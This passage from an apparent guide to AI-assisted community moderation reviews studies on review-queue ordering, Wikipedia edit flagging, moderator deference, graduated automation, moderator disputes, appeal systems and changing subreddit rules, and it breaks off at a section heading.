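An AI that only sorts the review queue leaves every decision to the moderators. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey of 110 moderators suggests that no single order, including putting the most likely violations first, would suit most of them. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 said they worked straight through it at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those arguments were still going on, and others with the oldest because they thought it was fairer to people who had waited longest. Some dealt with posts first because more people see them, and others with comments because those were more likely to contain personal attacks.

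The best order also depends on how an item reached the queue. If a member reports a comment, it usually stays visible, so the most harmful reported comments should come first. If AutoModerator has held a comment, the harm may be that nobody can read it. Several moderators check held items first so that they can quickly release good ones. An AI should sort held comments so that those most likely to be acceptable come first.

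An earlier study, *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024), simulated moderators working through a queue of reports. The results suggest that simple changes to the queue could make the work go better. But the simulation assumed that no new reports arrived and that moderators never re-sorted the list, and the paper presents it mainly as a demonstration of the method. The results are a reason to try sorting the queue in different ways, but they give little idea of how much time a real team would save.

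A shared ranking could even waste time. In the survey, 74.5% of moderators said they had worked on an item at the same time as a colleague. Some avoid this by starting in the middle or at the opposite end of the queue. If an AI gives everyone the same "most urgent" list, more of them will start at the top and duplicate each other's work. A better tool would divide the urgent items among the moderators who are online and let each person choose another order.

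Ranking doesn't help moderators understand an item once they open it. Over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes leave the queue to look for more context, and a few search outside Reddit. One moderator of a book subreddit, for example, searches the web to check whether a cover is real.

An AI could gather much of this context automatically, but it has to respect the team's limits on what counts. When a comment might be sarcastic, one moderator looks at how the member behaves in other communities. Another refuses to "punish a person for behavior outside of the sub". A tool that showed both moderators the member's full history would give the second one information that the team has decided shouldn't count.

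Summaries need particular care because they can leave out important context. An AI might summarise an exchange as "two members insult each other" and omit the earlier message in which they agreed to trade insults. The moderator would then have little reason to read the thread and might wrongly remove a comment. Showing the relevant messages in full, with a link to the rest, is safer because the moderator can spot a mistake with a few seconds of reading.

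### What happens when people see a flag

A suggested decision formally leaves the moderator in charge, but it can still change what the moderator does. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) measured this effect on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Ordinary editors do much of the moderation there, mainly by reverting (undoing) other people's edits. A machine-learning model scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. If the score passed a threshold, editors who had turned on flagging saw a coloured flag next to the edit.

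The researchers compared edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it. The two groups should be almost equally good on average, so the flag probably caused any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold. The estimates below are for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | About 6% | About 17% |
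| "Likely damaging" | About 25% | About 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | About 73% | About 80% |

Results at the highest threshold are harder to interpret because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that pass it. The flag roughly tripled the share of edits that people reverted at one of the other two thresholds and roughly doubled it at the other.

Flags increased reverts for both registered editors and people without an account, but the increase was larger for registered editors. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the revert rate rose from 13.5% to 19.2% for people without an account and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered editors. At "likely damaging", it rose from 33.5% to 50.2% and from 15.5% to 44.5%, respectively. The flags therefore made treatment more equal, largely by exposing questionable edits from people who had usually escaped scrutiny.

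Among registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile), many of whom are newcomers, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%. Among editors with a page, the rate rose from 4.0% to 7.4%. The tool thus widened this gap between newcomers and established editors while narrowing another. Checking the model alone would not have predicted this result, because its scores were biased against both unregistered editors and those without user pages.

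TeBlunthuis and colleagues also measured how often a third editor undid a revert, as a sign that the revert was unfair. When the reverted edit came from someone without an account, a "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of reverts undone from 3.08% to 2.81%. The researchers interpret this as evidence of fairer decisions, but the change is small, and the third editor might also have seen the flag and been less willing to object. The researchers found no clear change for editors without user pages.

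These results don't show whether editors defer to the model. More people may have looked at flagged edits and judged them independently, or the same number may have looked and trusted the flag. Either way, two nearly identical edits could be treated differently because they fell on opposite sides of an arbitrary threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that sorting edits by how likely they are to be vandalism, as the Wikipedia tool Huggle does, might avoid such sudden jumps.

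### Whether moderators defer to the AI

A small study of an AI that finds good contributions gives some evidence against simple deference. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Positive Queue, a browser extension that adds tools to Reddit's review queue. A separate model for each subreddit predicts whether a post or comment will receive a high score from members, and labels it on a scale from "Highly desirable" to "Highly undesirable". Moderators can then give the contribution an award, explain publicly what they liked, or add it to a weekly list of the best contributions.

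Five moderators tried the tool in one-hour sessions, using copies of 105 posts from a community they moderate. The researchers asked them to find posts and comments they wanted to see more of. The moderators were willing to overrule the model, which had labelled four of the 13 posts and about 30% of the comments they picked "Undesirable" or "Highly undesirable".

But four of the five had used the model's predictions to sort or filter the posts before choosing, so the model influenced which posts they looked at even when it didn't determine their choice. They were also working without a backlog while a researcher watched, and they were choosing posts to reward. A tired moderator with 200 reports to clear might be much more willing to accept a suggestion.

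They had good reason to overrule the model on comments. The researchers trained it to separate comments in the top quarter by score from those in the bottom half, and it was right 73.6% of the time on average, compared with about 67% for always answering "undesirable". Lambert and colleagues also regret the labels, because predicting that a post will get few upvotes isn't the same as judging it bad, and suggest wording such as "likely to be well received".

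Two moderators thought the model's mistakes could help them find good posts to highlight. If the model predicts that a post will do well but the post has few upvotes, members may have overlooked it. This could be useful in a community like r/AskHistorians, where good answers arrive late and miss the early votes. A wrong suggestion would usually result only in an undeserved compliment, so rewards are a fairly safe place to begin using AI. The moderators did foresee some problems, including accusations of favouritism and members downvoting the public explanations.

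A team can test whether its moderators defer to the tool by hiding its suggestions, for two weeks, on a random half of the comments it recommends removing. Suppose moderators remove 50 of 100 comments when they can't see the suggestion and 70 of 100 when they can. The suggestions are clearly changing decisions, but they might be helping moderators notice real violations. To check, colleagues who haven't seen the suggestions can judge all 200 comments. If they object to 5 removals in the first group and 20 in the second, most of the 20 extra removals are bad.

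For rules where the test found a problem, the tool could ask moderators to decide before it shows them its own answer. This takes longer, so the team may want to do it only for those rules.

### Holding and removing content

When an AI holds a comment, a moderator can release it with one click, but the delay may matter more than the effort of releasing it. If a useful answer is released six hours later, everyone may have left the discussion. In a Twitch chat, where messages scroll past in seconds, holding a message for even a minute is nearly the same as removing it.

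Holding comments for review also requires a moderator to be available. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a Facebook feature that holds every post in a group until a moderator approves it. The feature reduced low-quality posts, but moderators of very active groups had to organise shifts around the clock. Reviewing the history forum's 34 daily false alarms would take only 11 minutes at 20 seconds each, but if all the moderators live in one time zone, comments posted during their night could wait eight hours.

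Holding a comment for review is also, in practice, the same as removing it if nobody on the team checks the review queue. Reddit's moderators can see filtered content only in that queue, and four of the survey's respondents said they didn't use it. One of the four moderates two subreddits with millions of members each and relies heavily on AutoModerator and custom AI.

Automatic removal saves the most work but makes errors hard to find. When moderators check each comment the AI holds, they find and release the ones it held by mistake. Once the AI removes comments by itself, they learn of mistakes mostly from authors who notice and complain, and newcomers may not know that they can complain. Moderators should keep reviewing a random sample of automatic removals, even after the AI has built up a good record.

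Wikipedia has long used ClueBot NG, a machine learning bot, to remove vandalism automatically. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that communities usually reserve this kind of automation for the most clear-cut cases. Mistakes are also easier to repair on Wikipedia than on Reddit, because the old version stays in the page's public history and any editor can normally restore it. On Reddit, only a moderator can restore a comment that the AI has removed. An error rate that is acceptable on Wikipedia may therefore not be acceptable in another community.

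### Granting power one rule at a time

Since a model may be good at finding insults and bad at finding speculation, the team should decide how much power it gets separately for each local rule. The history forum might start like this:

| Local rule | Power at the start | Highest power for now |
|---|---|---|
| Titles must end with a question mark | Block the draft and explain how to fix it | Block the draft |
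| No answers that consist only of a link | Hold | Remove |
| No insults aimed at members | Suggest a decision | Hold |
| Answers must not be speculative | Advise the author | Suggest a decision |
| No questions asked in bad faith | Add context | Add context |

The forum can automate the rule about titles immediately because software can check it exactly without an LLM, and the author can fix the problem in seconds. The forum can also use simple patterns to find link-only answers, but it should hold these at first in case the rule has an unwritten exception.

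The rule against bad-faith questions depends on why someone is asking. The same question about a massacre could come from a curious student or from someone trying to spread denial. Moderators may need to read the person's earlier comments or ask a follow-up question, and even then they may disagree. Reddit's Rules Hub already offers to judge posts against the intent of a rule, but a stranger's intent is harder to judge. For rules that depend on a member's intent, the AI should gather evidence or give advice and leave the decision to a person.

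Before an AI moves from suggesting decisions to holding comments, the team should know how many it would hold each day and whether someone can review them quickly. The team should also have run the test for deference, because if moderators agree with whatever the AI suggests, their agreement doesn't show that it is accurate. False alarms also shouldn't fall mainly on newcomers, since they may be the least likely to wait or complain.

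The AI needs a longer record before it moves from holding comments to removing them. Suppose it has held 300 comments for breaking one rule, and moderators have released three of them. The observed error rate is 1%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be nearly 3%. At 50 removals a week, that could mean three wrong removals every two weeks. The team might accept this for answers that consist only of a link, because the author can easily write a better one, but perhaps not for a rule where each removal also counts towards a ban.

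No study has tested this whole procedure, and the figure of 300 is only a suggestion. A small forum might take a year to collect that many cases, and could reasonably leave the AI holding comments for review. If moderators release 40 of the 300, they should not let the AI remove comments. If authors are also waiting a long time, moderators should return the AI to making suggestions.

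## Handling disagreement between moderators and appeals by members

Suppose a history forum's AI holds a reply about an abandoned village for review because it contains "I'd guess". One moderator releases the reply, and an hour later another removes it as speculation. The reply is now a disputed case, meaning that two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. Its author saw it appear and then disappear, and can appeal only to the same team that disagreed about it.

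### How often moderators reverse one another

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits, covering about 4.3 million approvals and removals. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs. Most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so a quiet hobby community might have fewer disputes.

The researchers found that 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total, belonged to disputed cases, and they describe this as one case in seven. But every disputed case contains at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 disputed cases. The logs cover 3.7 million comments, so moderators disputed at most 8% of them, or about one in 13.

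The figures on who disagrees with whom are harder to use. About 54% of disputed actions come from cases that involved only people, yet 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. The first figure counts actions and the second counts cases, so both could be true, but only if disputes among people were implausibly long. Only 7.8% of disputes began and ended with a person, and disputes involving a bot can't number more than about 133,000. That leaves at most 11,300 disputes among people alone to account for 311,465 actions, or about 28 each. Unless the two figures cover different sets of cases, at least one is wrong, and a builder shouldn't rely on either.

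In 93% of the disputes in which a human moderator reversed a bot, the bot had removed something and the moderator immediately approved it. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

The researchers counted a bot's removal as undisputed if nobody reviewed it, so this 93% isn't the bots' error rate. Bots took almost 1.9 million actions. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot...", and moderators rarely restored them. A filter's removals can therefore go undisputed because they were correct or because nobody checked them.

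The data also stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these bots were mostly keyword filters. An LLM is unlikely to misread "entrenched", but it might often mistake a cautious inference for speculation. A team that adopts an LLM will probably see different disputes, and perhaps fewer of them.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average, with a plausible range of 37 to 65 days. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. A 51-day difference is weak evidence for this, given that the moderators in the sample joined over a period of 13 years. The researchers also treated the last action in each case as the correct one, so whoever acted last was right by definition. Junior moderators may instead hesitate to overrule senior colleagues, as the r/AskHistorians team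 seems to have done with Becca.

### Which rules cause disputes

Moderators and bots left a usable reason for only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. Among these, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when members of one community enter another in large numbers to sway a discussion) also made up larger shares of the disputed cases, while formatting and spam were more common among the undisputed.

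This supports the history forum's plan to automate its rule about question marks and leave bad-faith questions to people.

Even so, moderators agreed about most trolling. If they disputed 8% of all cases, the most that the logs allow, the shares above imply that they disputed about 15% of trolling cases:

(0.08 × 0.10) / (0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

A team that sent every suspected troll to a group discussion would therefore waste much of its time. The rate can also differ sharply between communities. In the gaming subreddits, moderators disputed 61% of the cases in the broad "content" category, probably because of bad keyword filters.

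Complaints about moderators were another common subject of disputes. Moderators across Reddit tend to remove such criticism, but judging from these logs, moderators on the same team don't always agree that they should.

### Whether a model can settle them

Alipour and colleagues tested six LLMs on 24,000 cases. They gave each model the comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to remove or approve the comment. They scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals.

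Averaging the F1 scores for removals and approvals stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments and a model removes all 100. Its F1 for removals is 0.67, because it catches every violation but half its removals are wrong. Its F1 for approvals is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.33, lower than the score of about 0.50 from flipping a coin.

| Type of case | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
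|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B, the best model overall, did little better than a coin flip on disputes among people. But it did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so a low score doesn't show that moderators disagree. The mix of outcomes also affects the scores. Disputes with a bot usually end in approval, so the sample of disputes among people probably contains more removals than approvals. If 80% were removals, a coin flip would score 0.45, and Llama's 0.51 would look slightly better.

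When moderators disagree about a case, either answer matches some moderator's judgement, so the score measures only how often the model picked the side that acted last.

The researchers argue that disputes among people are inherently hard and that better models may not solve the problem. Their evidence is a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI), which shows how much a comment's text helps a trained model predict the outcome:

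PVI = log₂ P(outcome, given the text) − log₂ P(outcome, without the text)

Half the cases in the sample ended in removal, so without the text the model gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.5. PVI is 1 if reading the text makes the model certain of the actual outcome, and negative if the text misleads it. One disputed comment, which began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", scored −2.41 because the model gave only a 9% chance to removal, the actual outcome.

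PVI was lower for disputes among people than for their undisputed decisions. However, the model behind this measure had only the comment. Whatever made that cheerful remark a violation may have been in the thread or the author's history, where a moderator or an AI with access to them could find it. The LLMs in the test didn't have the thread either, and newer ones might do better even without it. The results are a good reason not to let an AI that has only the comment break ties between moderators, but they don't rule out AI help altogether.

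### Sending likely splits to a panel

An AI can also leave the decision to people and predict when one person shouldn't make it alone. Venire, the system that Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit's review queue, works like this:

1. A model learns from the moderation log how each moderator tends to decide. It receives a marker for the moderator's identity along with the comment, so it can learn that one person is stricter than another.
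2. For each new item, the model predicts how every moderator on the team would vote.
3. It recommends a panel if it expects less than 70% of the team to be on one side. It also warns a moderator who enters a decision that at least 80% of the team would probably oppose.
4. The moderator decides whether to start a panel, and can start one without a recommendation.
5. The item stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. They can't see earlier votes until they cast their own, and the majority decides.

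Suppose Ines, Tom and Ruth moderate the history forum. For the reply about the village, the model gives an 85% chance that Ines would remove it, 30% that Tom would and 20% that Ruth would. It predicts two votes to one for leaving the reply up. The larger side has only 67% of the team, so Venire recommends a panel, as it would for any predicted split in a team of three. Without a panel, whoever opens the reply first decides whether to remove it. If the predicted votes are right and each moderator is equally likely to open it first, the reply has a one in three chance of removal without a panel, whereas a panel would always leave it up.

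Panels take more work, so their benefit depends on choosing the right cases. Suppose a team gets 100 reports and would agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. A third moderator votes only if the first two disagree. The model sends 30 of the reported comments to panels, including 16 of the 20 that would split the team.

| Who reviews the comments | Votes needed | Decisions against the majority |
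|---|---|---|
| One moderator each | 100 | About 7 |
| A panel for every comment | About 213 | 0 |
| A panel for the 30 the model picks | About 141 | About 1 |

Koshy and colleagues ran a similar simulation on comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels achieved most of the consistency of sending them all. The best method was to pick comments on which the first decision differed from the predicted majority. Picking the comments most likely to divide people didn't make decisions more consistent, because when opinion is almost evenly split, a panel of three can easily decide either way.

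A second test was closer to real moderation. Paid participants applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility to comments from that subreddit, and each training comment had a single judgement, as most do in a real log. This time, about 60% of comments had to go to panels to get a similar result. The model correctly predicted whether a comment would divide people 62% of the time, the same as human guessers. But based on the paper's error rates, predicting agreement every time would have scored about 61%. A volunteer team should plan to send about 60% of comments to panels.

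Six moderators from other communities then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they were unsure, for example about whether calling someone a Marxist was an insult. Five said the predictions affected whether they started a panel, most often when a prediction differed from their own judgment. Four took a matching prediction as a reason not to start one. Three said the predictions didn't change their view of whether to remove a comment, but people can't always tell what has influenced them.

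No community has used Venire for its everyday moderation. In earlier interviews, one moderator pointed out that if an answer takes three days, discussion of the post has already ended. Another suggested using panels to review decisions after a moderator has acted, so that nobody has to wait. That would suit the history forum's rule against speculation, as long as the comment stays up until the panel votes.

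### Explaining removals to members

Members rarely see any of this deliberation. One person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) warned that unexplained decisions can frustrate members and fracture a community. Explanations may also save work, since *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which explaining removals made people less likely to break rules again. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that removal by itself reduced members' later violations in r/ChangeMyView, at least for a while, but couldn't show that it caused any other improvement.

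It may also matter who sends the explanation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million explanations that Reddit members received between 2021 and 2025. They estimated the probability that each recipient had then complied, meaning the person neither posted far less nor kept having posts removed. This probability was 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a shared team account. Members withdrew most after messages from shared accounts.

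Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgement. However, bots and human moderators deal with different problems. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as an account being too new, compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts. Someone who waits a week for their account to qualify counts as complying without changing their behaviour. The difference in compliance persisted within each type of violation and was largest for harmful content, but even there moderators may have handled the worst offenders themselves. The study doesn't justify replacing a moderator's message with a bot's.

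Its findings about wording have a similar weakness. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations when the original post was harmful or of poor quality, perhaps because moderators write more to people who cause more trouble. Messages in which moderators reasoned through the problem were associated with fewer repeat violations of formatting rules, which are easy to follow once someone understands them.

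A short message that names the problem and a remedy is a sensible default. The history forum could write: "We removed your answer because it gives no evidence that plague emptied the village. Add a source and reply here, and a moderator will look again." An AI can draft this, but a moderator should check the reason, since a model can flag the right comment under the wrong rule. If the AI removed the answer by itself, the message should say so.

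### Making appeals manageable

Promising that a moderator will review a decision creates work, especially when members appeal bans. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) found that a banned member could appeal with one sentence, while moderators might then read the person's history, ask questions and put up with abuse. The moderators still wanted to talk to people directly, partly because these conversations sometimes showed that a moderator had missed a joke. They didn't want software to reject appeals, since it might mistake a sincere question about a slur for an insult.

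AppealMod asks banned members to do more of the work first. When a member appeals, a bot replies with a form. The member copies out the reason for the ban, explains what happened, says what they might do differently, and describes the rule in their own words. They also pick which of five comments the community should allow. The appeal stays hidden until they finish, then moves to the top of the moderators' inbox with a summary of the answers. A person makes the decision and the bot follows a fixed script, so none of this requires an LLM.

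For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned people who appealed bans from r/pics, a community of over 29 million members, to either AppealMod or the ordinary process. Moderators saw 30% of the appeals that went through AppealMod but granted about as many as in the other group. People abandoned 91.3% of the appeals that a toxicity classifier had marked as abusive. The classifier made some mistakes, such as giving a high toxicity score to an apology that quoted the original insult, but these should have been equally common in both groups.

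Similar numbers of successful appeals don't show that the right people succeeded. Moderators said they were more likely to forgive someone who apologised, and the form asks how the person would behave differently, but someone banned by mistake has nothing to apologise for. A person who writes English poorly may also give up on a form that a persistent troll completes. The experiment couldn't detect these problems because it measured success by the moderators' own decisions.

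A team that copies this system could make the first question "Do you think we made a mistake?" and send anyone who answers yes straight to a moderator who wasn't involved in the ban. This would save less time, since trolls can answer yes too. The form also depends on a clear explanation of the ban. In an early trial, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them. For a single removed comment, where less is at stake, a one-sentence appeal should be enough.

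### Letting members judge

Even a fair appeal may not satisfy a member who distrusts the whole moderation team. One alternative is a digital jury, in which a random group of members hears the case and votes. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fan and Zhang proposed this in 2020 and that users considered it fairer than platforms' existing procedures. In later research by Hu and colleagues, the same jury judged similar cases twice without its members realising they had already worked together. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever view the majority began with, so a jury can be consistent without having been persuaded by the better argument.

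Members may not accept a jury's decision either. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. People rated panels of experts as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who made it. The study left out community moderation, so it doesn't show how members of a small forum would compare a jury with moderators they know.

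Members of some Chinese art communities pay artists to draw anime-style characters by hand, and often suspect them of secretly using AI. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet that these communities created to settle such accusations. The accuser and the artist usually each give an intermediary two or three times the price of a commission. The accuser then sets a new subject, and the artist draws it live. Artists and experienced buyers compare the two pictures and vote on whether AI produced the original. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that it had.

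The test shows whether an artist can draw something similar, but not whether they drew the original. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest one could fail because of nerves or exhaustion. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the result. Refusing to take part also looks like guilt. Another artist thought finishing a hand-drawn picture would be enough to win, and found out only after losing that it wasn't.

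None of the finished cases that participants described ended in the artist's favour; either the accuser won or somebody withdrew. This doesn't show how many accusations were false, especially as the researchers interviewed only three accused artists. Artists lost commissions and closed accounts, and one reported online abuse to the police. Most participants still thought the practice was worthwhile as a deterrent, because the commission platforms couldn't settle the question.

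Moderators who suspect members of posting AI-generated text face a similar problem, and r/AskHistorians has banned real people by mistake. If its team asks members to demonstrate how they write, it should do this in private, let someone other than the accuser set the task, and never count a refusal as proof. The team should first define which uses of AI it forbids. The art communities opposed AI but had no written rule on using it for ideas or reference images, and members disagreed about whether that counted, so some accusations were really disagreements about what was allowed.

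### Whether AI should reduce disagreement or expose it

An AI could reduce disputes by showing each moderator how the rest of the team would probably vote. Members would get more consistent decisions, which matters in political communities. An r/ChangeMyView moderator told Koshy and colleagues that people won't take part unless they think the rules apply equally to Republicans and Communists. Having fewer disputes would also save volunteers' time. Another moderator, who had a job and a child, said that building consensus wasn't always worth the effort. And moderators have nothing to learn from some disputes, like the one over "entrenched".

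Moderators may stop disagreeing without having settled anything. Suppose Ines sees a prediction that Tom and Ruth would leave a cautious guess up, and goes along with them. The log records agreement, and a model trained on it will predict even more agreement, although nobody has asked Ines why she objected. New moderators could be particularly affected. Those who tried Venire liked using its predictions to learn the community's standards, but someone who learns the majority's view first may never question it. The r/AskHistorians team restored two good answers only because Keith questioned removals that his colleagues had already accepted.

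Alipour and colleagues argue that disputes help teams set precedents and agree on standards. Their logs record reversals but not conversations, so they can't show how often this happens. In Koshy and colleagues' first interviews, three of the eight moderators did expect that finding hidden disagreements would lead to better rules. One wanted to see where their own decisions differed from the team's so that the team could discuss the rule.

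The case for exposing disagreement is strongest when the dispute is about what a rule means. An AI can help by grouping similar disputes. Suppose the history forum has 40 disputes in a month, of which 25 come from a bad filter, nine from moderators clicking the wrong button or missing context, and six from cautious guesses like the one about the village. The team should fix the filter and correct the moderators' mistakes without a meeting, but discuss the six guesses. Ines should give her reasons before anyone sees the predicted votes.

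If the team agrees, it can record the exception and restore any answers it wrongly removed. If it doesn't, it should mark the question as open and have the AI pass such replies to a moderator without suggesting a decision. The team should tell authors that the moderators disagreed, since saying "you broke the rule" would overstate the team's certainty.

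## Keeping the AI in step with rules that change

When the history forum's moderators agree on a new exception, the old rule remains in the model's prompt, the stored precedents, the warnings that authors see while they write and the standard removal messages. If the team updates only its rules page, the AI will keep enforcing a rule that the community has dropped. How much work this creates depends on which rules change and how often.

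### How often rules change

*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) traces rule changes using old copies of subreddit pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The dataset covers 67,545 different rules from 5,225 English-language communities, which together produced about two-thirds of Reddit's activity between April 2018 and December 2023. A community's set of rules lasted 378 days on average before it changed, so a typical team would need to update its AI about once a year. The archive rarely saves the pages of very small communities, so the figure may not hold for them.

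The researchers also used an AI model to classify 3.8 million posts and comments about moderation. On average, 11% were positive, 32% were negative and the rest were neutral. For 6,645 occasions when a community added a rule, they compared the following year with the year before. Just after the addition, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither share differed clearly from its earlier level.

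The analysis had no comparison group of similar communities that added no rules, so it doesn't show that the new rules caused the improvement. Moderators often add a rule after an incident, when they are probably also talking to members more than usual. Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members respond partly to the sign that moderators are paying attention. Recovery from a bad month is a less convincing explanation, since views would then have stayed above the previous year's average instead of sinking back to it. The gain is too small and brief to justify adding rules.

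There were too few additions of each type to compare their effects. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) is the better source on which kinds of rule change most. It followed 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that, relative to how common they were, rules about enforcement, such as when moderators may ban someone, changed most, while rules against harassment and off-topic posts changed least.

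This ranking is more useful than the rates it is based on. The researchers had fewer than five archived pages per subreddit on average, so several changes could have happened between one page and the next. They also counted the rules in each category, which misses changes of wording. If a community replaced "No memes" with "Memes only on Fridays", the count would stay the same, but an AI with the old rule would wrongly treat Friday memes as violations.

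### Whether older communities stop changing

If a community's rules become fixed as it ages, a team could set up its AI once and mostly leave it alone. To check whether this happens, Van Koevering and colleagues sorted communities into seven "regimes" by their mix of rules. Minimalist communities have few rules of any kind. Basic Civility communities mainly forbid harassment, Content Curation communities regulate topic and format, and Safety & Non-Commercial communities restrict advertising as well as abuse. Broad Regulation communities cover the widest range of subjects, including politics and hate speech, while Strict Regulation communities concentrate on format, spam and enforcement. The last group, Other, has rules too unusual to classify.

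Between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% of each year's new communities started out Minimalist. Later communities increasingly launched with a ready-made set of rules about civility or content. Existing communities also tended to add regulation, moving to a heavier regime 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. Because about 41% of these moves were toward lighter regulation, the researchers go too far in calling the drift irreversible.

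The evidence that communities' rules harden with age is mixed. Older communities were slower to adopt rules about hate speech, spam, voting and enforcement, but quicker to adopt rules about staying on topic. They were also more likely to move into Strict Regulation. The monthly effects are small but add up. By the paper's estimates, a community five years older than another has about 34% lower odds of adopting a hate-speech rule and 43% higher odds of adopting an off-topic rule. Even the lower odds for hate-speech rules may not reflect hardening, since a community that has managed for ten years without one may never have needed it.

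Larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule, so size worked against hardening. The analysis covers only the adoption of new kinds of rule, and a community that has stopped adding them can still revise its existing rules. Builders should therefore plan for the yearly change that Leibmann and colleagues reported, even in an old community. Rules about civility are stable enough to fine-tune a model on, but details of enforcement should go in the prompt.

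Rule changes can also come in bursts. Van Koevering and colleagues found spikes in major rule changes around Reddit's 2018 redesign and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At such times, a moderation team may need a new rule within hours.

### Rules on AI-generated content

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off another round of rule-making. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI-generated content. The moderators worried about inaccurate posts, fewer real exchanges between people, and spam that was harder to spot. The researchers sought out communities with these restrictions, so the interviews don't represent Reddit as a whole.

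Some communities had already changed their rules on AI. r/CryptoCurrency at first let members write part of a post with AI if they disclosed it. Many didn't, quality fell, and the community decided on a ban. In r/museum, members objected to AI images and the moderators banned them. The moderators then slowly let the images back in, and members protested again.

Communities also differed on which uses of AI to allow. r/WritingPrompts bans all of them because it exists for people to practise writing. One r/AskHistorians moderator would accept an answer that an expert wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT.

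To measure how far rules about AI had spread, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The number with a rule about AI more than doubled, though only to 1.2% of the total. Many subreddits have no written rules. Of the 99,969 that had some in November 2024, 4,251 (about 4%) had one about AI. In the largest 1% of communities, the share was 17%.

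Communities' rules now differ so much that an AI trained on one community's decisions could make exactly the wrong decisions in another. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes creative subreddits that ban AI art and others that limit how often members may post it. r/aianimeart accepts only AI art, and r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether a picture was made with AI.

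Even a minor change in procedure can break a tool. In r/RealOrAI, members judge whether pictures, videos and audio clips are genuine. Each post used to need "[GUESS]" or "[HELP]" in its title, but in March 2026 the community switched to coloured labels below the title, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). A filter that still required the old prefixes would have rejected posts that followed the new rule.

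An assistant built before a community banned AI text would probably approve most of it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT why the medieval village disappeared and posts the reply in the history forum. The reply is polite, stays on topic and cites three books, so it breaks none of the older rules the assistant was built to enforce. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) found a similar pattern in communities for people recovering from opioid use, where GPT-4's replies were most likely to conform to the written rules on conduct, such as respecting people's anonymity. The paper warns that a reply can conform superficially and still put the person asking at risk.

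If a community bans AI-written answers, a model fine-tuned on earlier removals will have no examples of the new violation, and a search for precedents will find polished answers that moderators approved before the ban. The team could add the ban to a prompt the same day, but it's often impossible to tell from the text alone whether AI wrote an answer. The moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed relied on telltale phrases, account histories and detection tools they didn't fully trust. One said a tool had flagged every poem as AI-written. For a rule like this, the assistant should only gather evidence, for example by checking whether any books an answer mentions exist.

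### How well models follow a changed rule

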